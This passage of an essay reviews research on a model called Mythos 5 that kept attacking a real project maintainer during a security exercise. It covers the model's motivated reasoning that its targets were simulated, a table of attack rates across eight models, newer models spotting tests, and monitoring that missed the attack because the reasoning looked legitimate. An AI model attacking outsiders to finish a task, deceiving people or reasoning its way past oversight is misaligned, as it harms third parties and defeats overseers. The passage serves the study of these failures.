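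In some runs, they then let Mythos 5 continue the task for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the internet so that nobody could get hurt. In the others, they asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section to the summary that told it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the fall is far too large to be chance.

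So a prohibition had a large effect, while facts about who would get hurt had none. A person who understood the harm would not normally need the prohibition. If the model's answers fairly reflect its judgement, this is a small but real example of knowing without caring.

Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

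### Did the model think it was a game?

Security exercises often include invented people, and in the original run Mythos 5 called its targets "personas". If it sincerely believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, its mistake was about the facts. It would then be more like an actor who picks up a real gun, thinking it is a prop, than a villain who knows what he is doing.

The model's reasons for thinking so were poor. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI. But plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and that such a file would turn up in 30% of invented projects and 30% of real ones. The chance after finding it would be

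(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 20%,

exactly what it was before.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave when asked about the maintainer. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones from the same company, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain it. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue, which was that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning". In an earlier incident described in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Mythos 5 correctly concluded that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

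The excuse is better for the replay, where the maintainer really was simulated. A model that realized this would have had a good reason to ignore the edits, and Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason. But in a larger test with similar simulated surroundings, Mythos 5 concluded in fewer than 10% of runs that its tools were returning invented results, and it said more often that the internet services were real than that they were simulated. Suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain an attack rate of 100%.

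Alternatively, the model may not have considered the question until someone asked. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked included explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A direct question makes the model consider the harm, whereas during a long and difficult task it may work only on the next step. If so, Mythos 5 had the knowledge but did not use it. Someone on the comprehension side could reasonably call that incomplete understanding, just as we hesitate to say someone understands a law of physics they regularly misapply. The written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced the model, so a model that wrote nothing about harm may still have considered it.

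The explanations probably overlap. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing tasks, though they call their evidence indirect because they don't know the details of how the models were trained. If they are right, the agent resembles the sycophantic chatbot, because training rewarded each for something that is usually useful, finishing tasks or pleasing users, and this led to bad behaviour in the cases that mattered most.

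### Better judgement or better at spotting tests?

In the larger test, researchers gave eight models 100 invented security challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping, when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
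| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both got a perfect score, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 could be much more dangerous.

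Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, and the company suggests that better training may be part of the reason. AISI is less sure, because the newer models also recognised much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test might not behave well otherwise, and the test can't distinguish it from a model that would behave well anyway. Understanding makes this problem worse, since a model needs a fairly good grasp of its situation to notice a test.

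Some evidence suggests that judgement can restrain a model. XenoSpectrum reports that attacks were less common when a model recognised the harm early, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun. The timing of this judgement may therefore matter a great deal. A developer could make an agent assess the harm of every action that affects an outsider before taking it, or give that assessment to a second model that is not working to finish the task.

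### Why METR thought the risk of catastrophe was low

METR, which evaluates the dangers of AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, even though an agent that lies to strangers to complete an exercise sounds like an early version of the machine Bostrom feared. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, rather than safeguards or training the models to behave well. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

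The July attack fits that view. Mythos 5 was willing to deceive people, but it chose a useless target and a student caught it, so it fell well short of the general competence that the comprehension side thinks a catastrophe requires.

This reason for calling the risk low is not very reassuring, because capabilities are what developers are working hardest to improve. Human checks may also become less effective. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in the earlier incident, because the model's written reasoning made the attack look like a legitimate part of an exercise. Jurkovic and colleagues, who saw examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, thought the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

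Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much more access to the company's data, again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it also found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's October verdict was reassuring because the models' capabilities were limited, and AI research is the work most likely to remove those limits.
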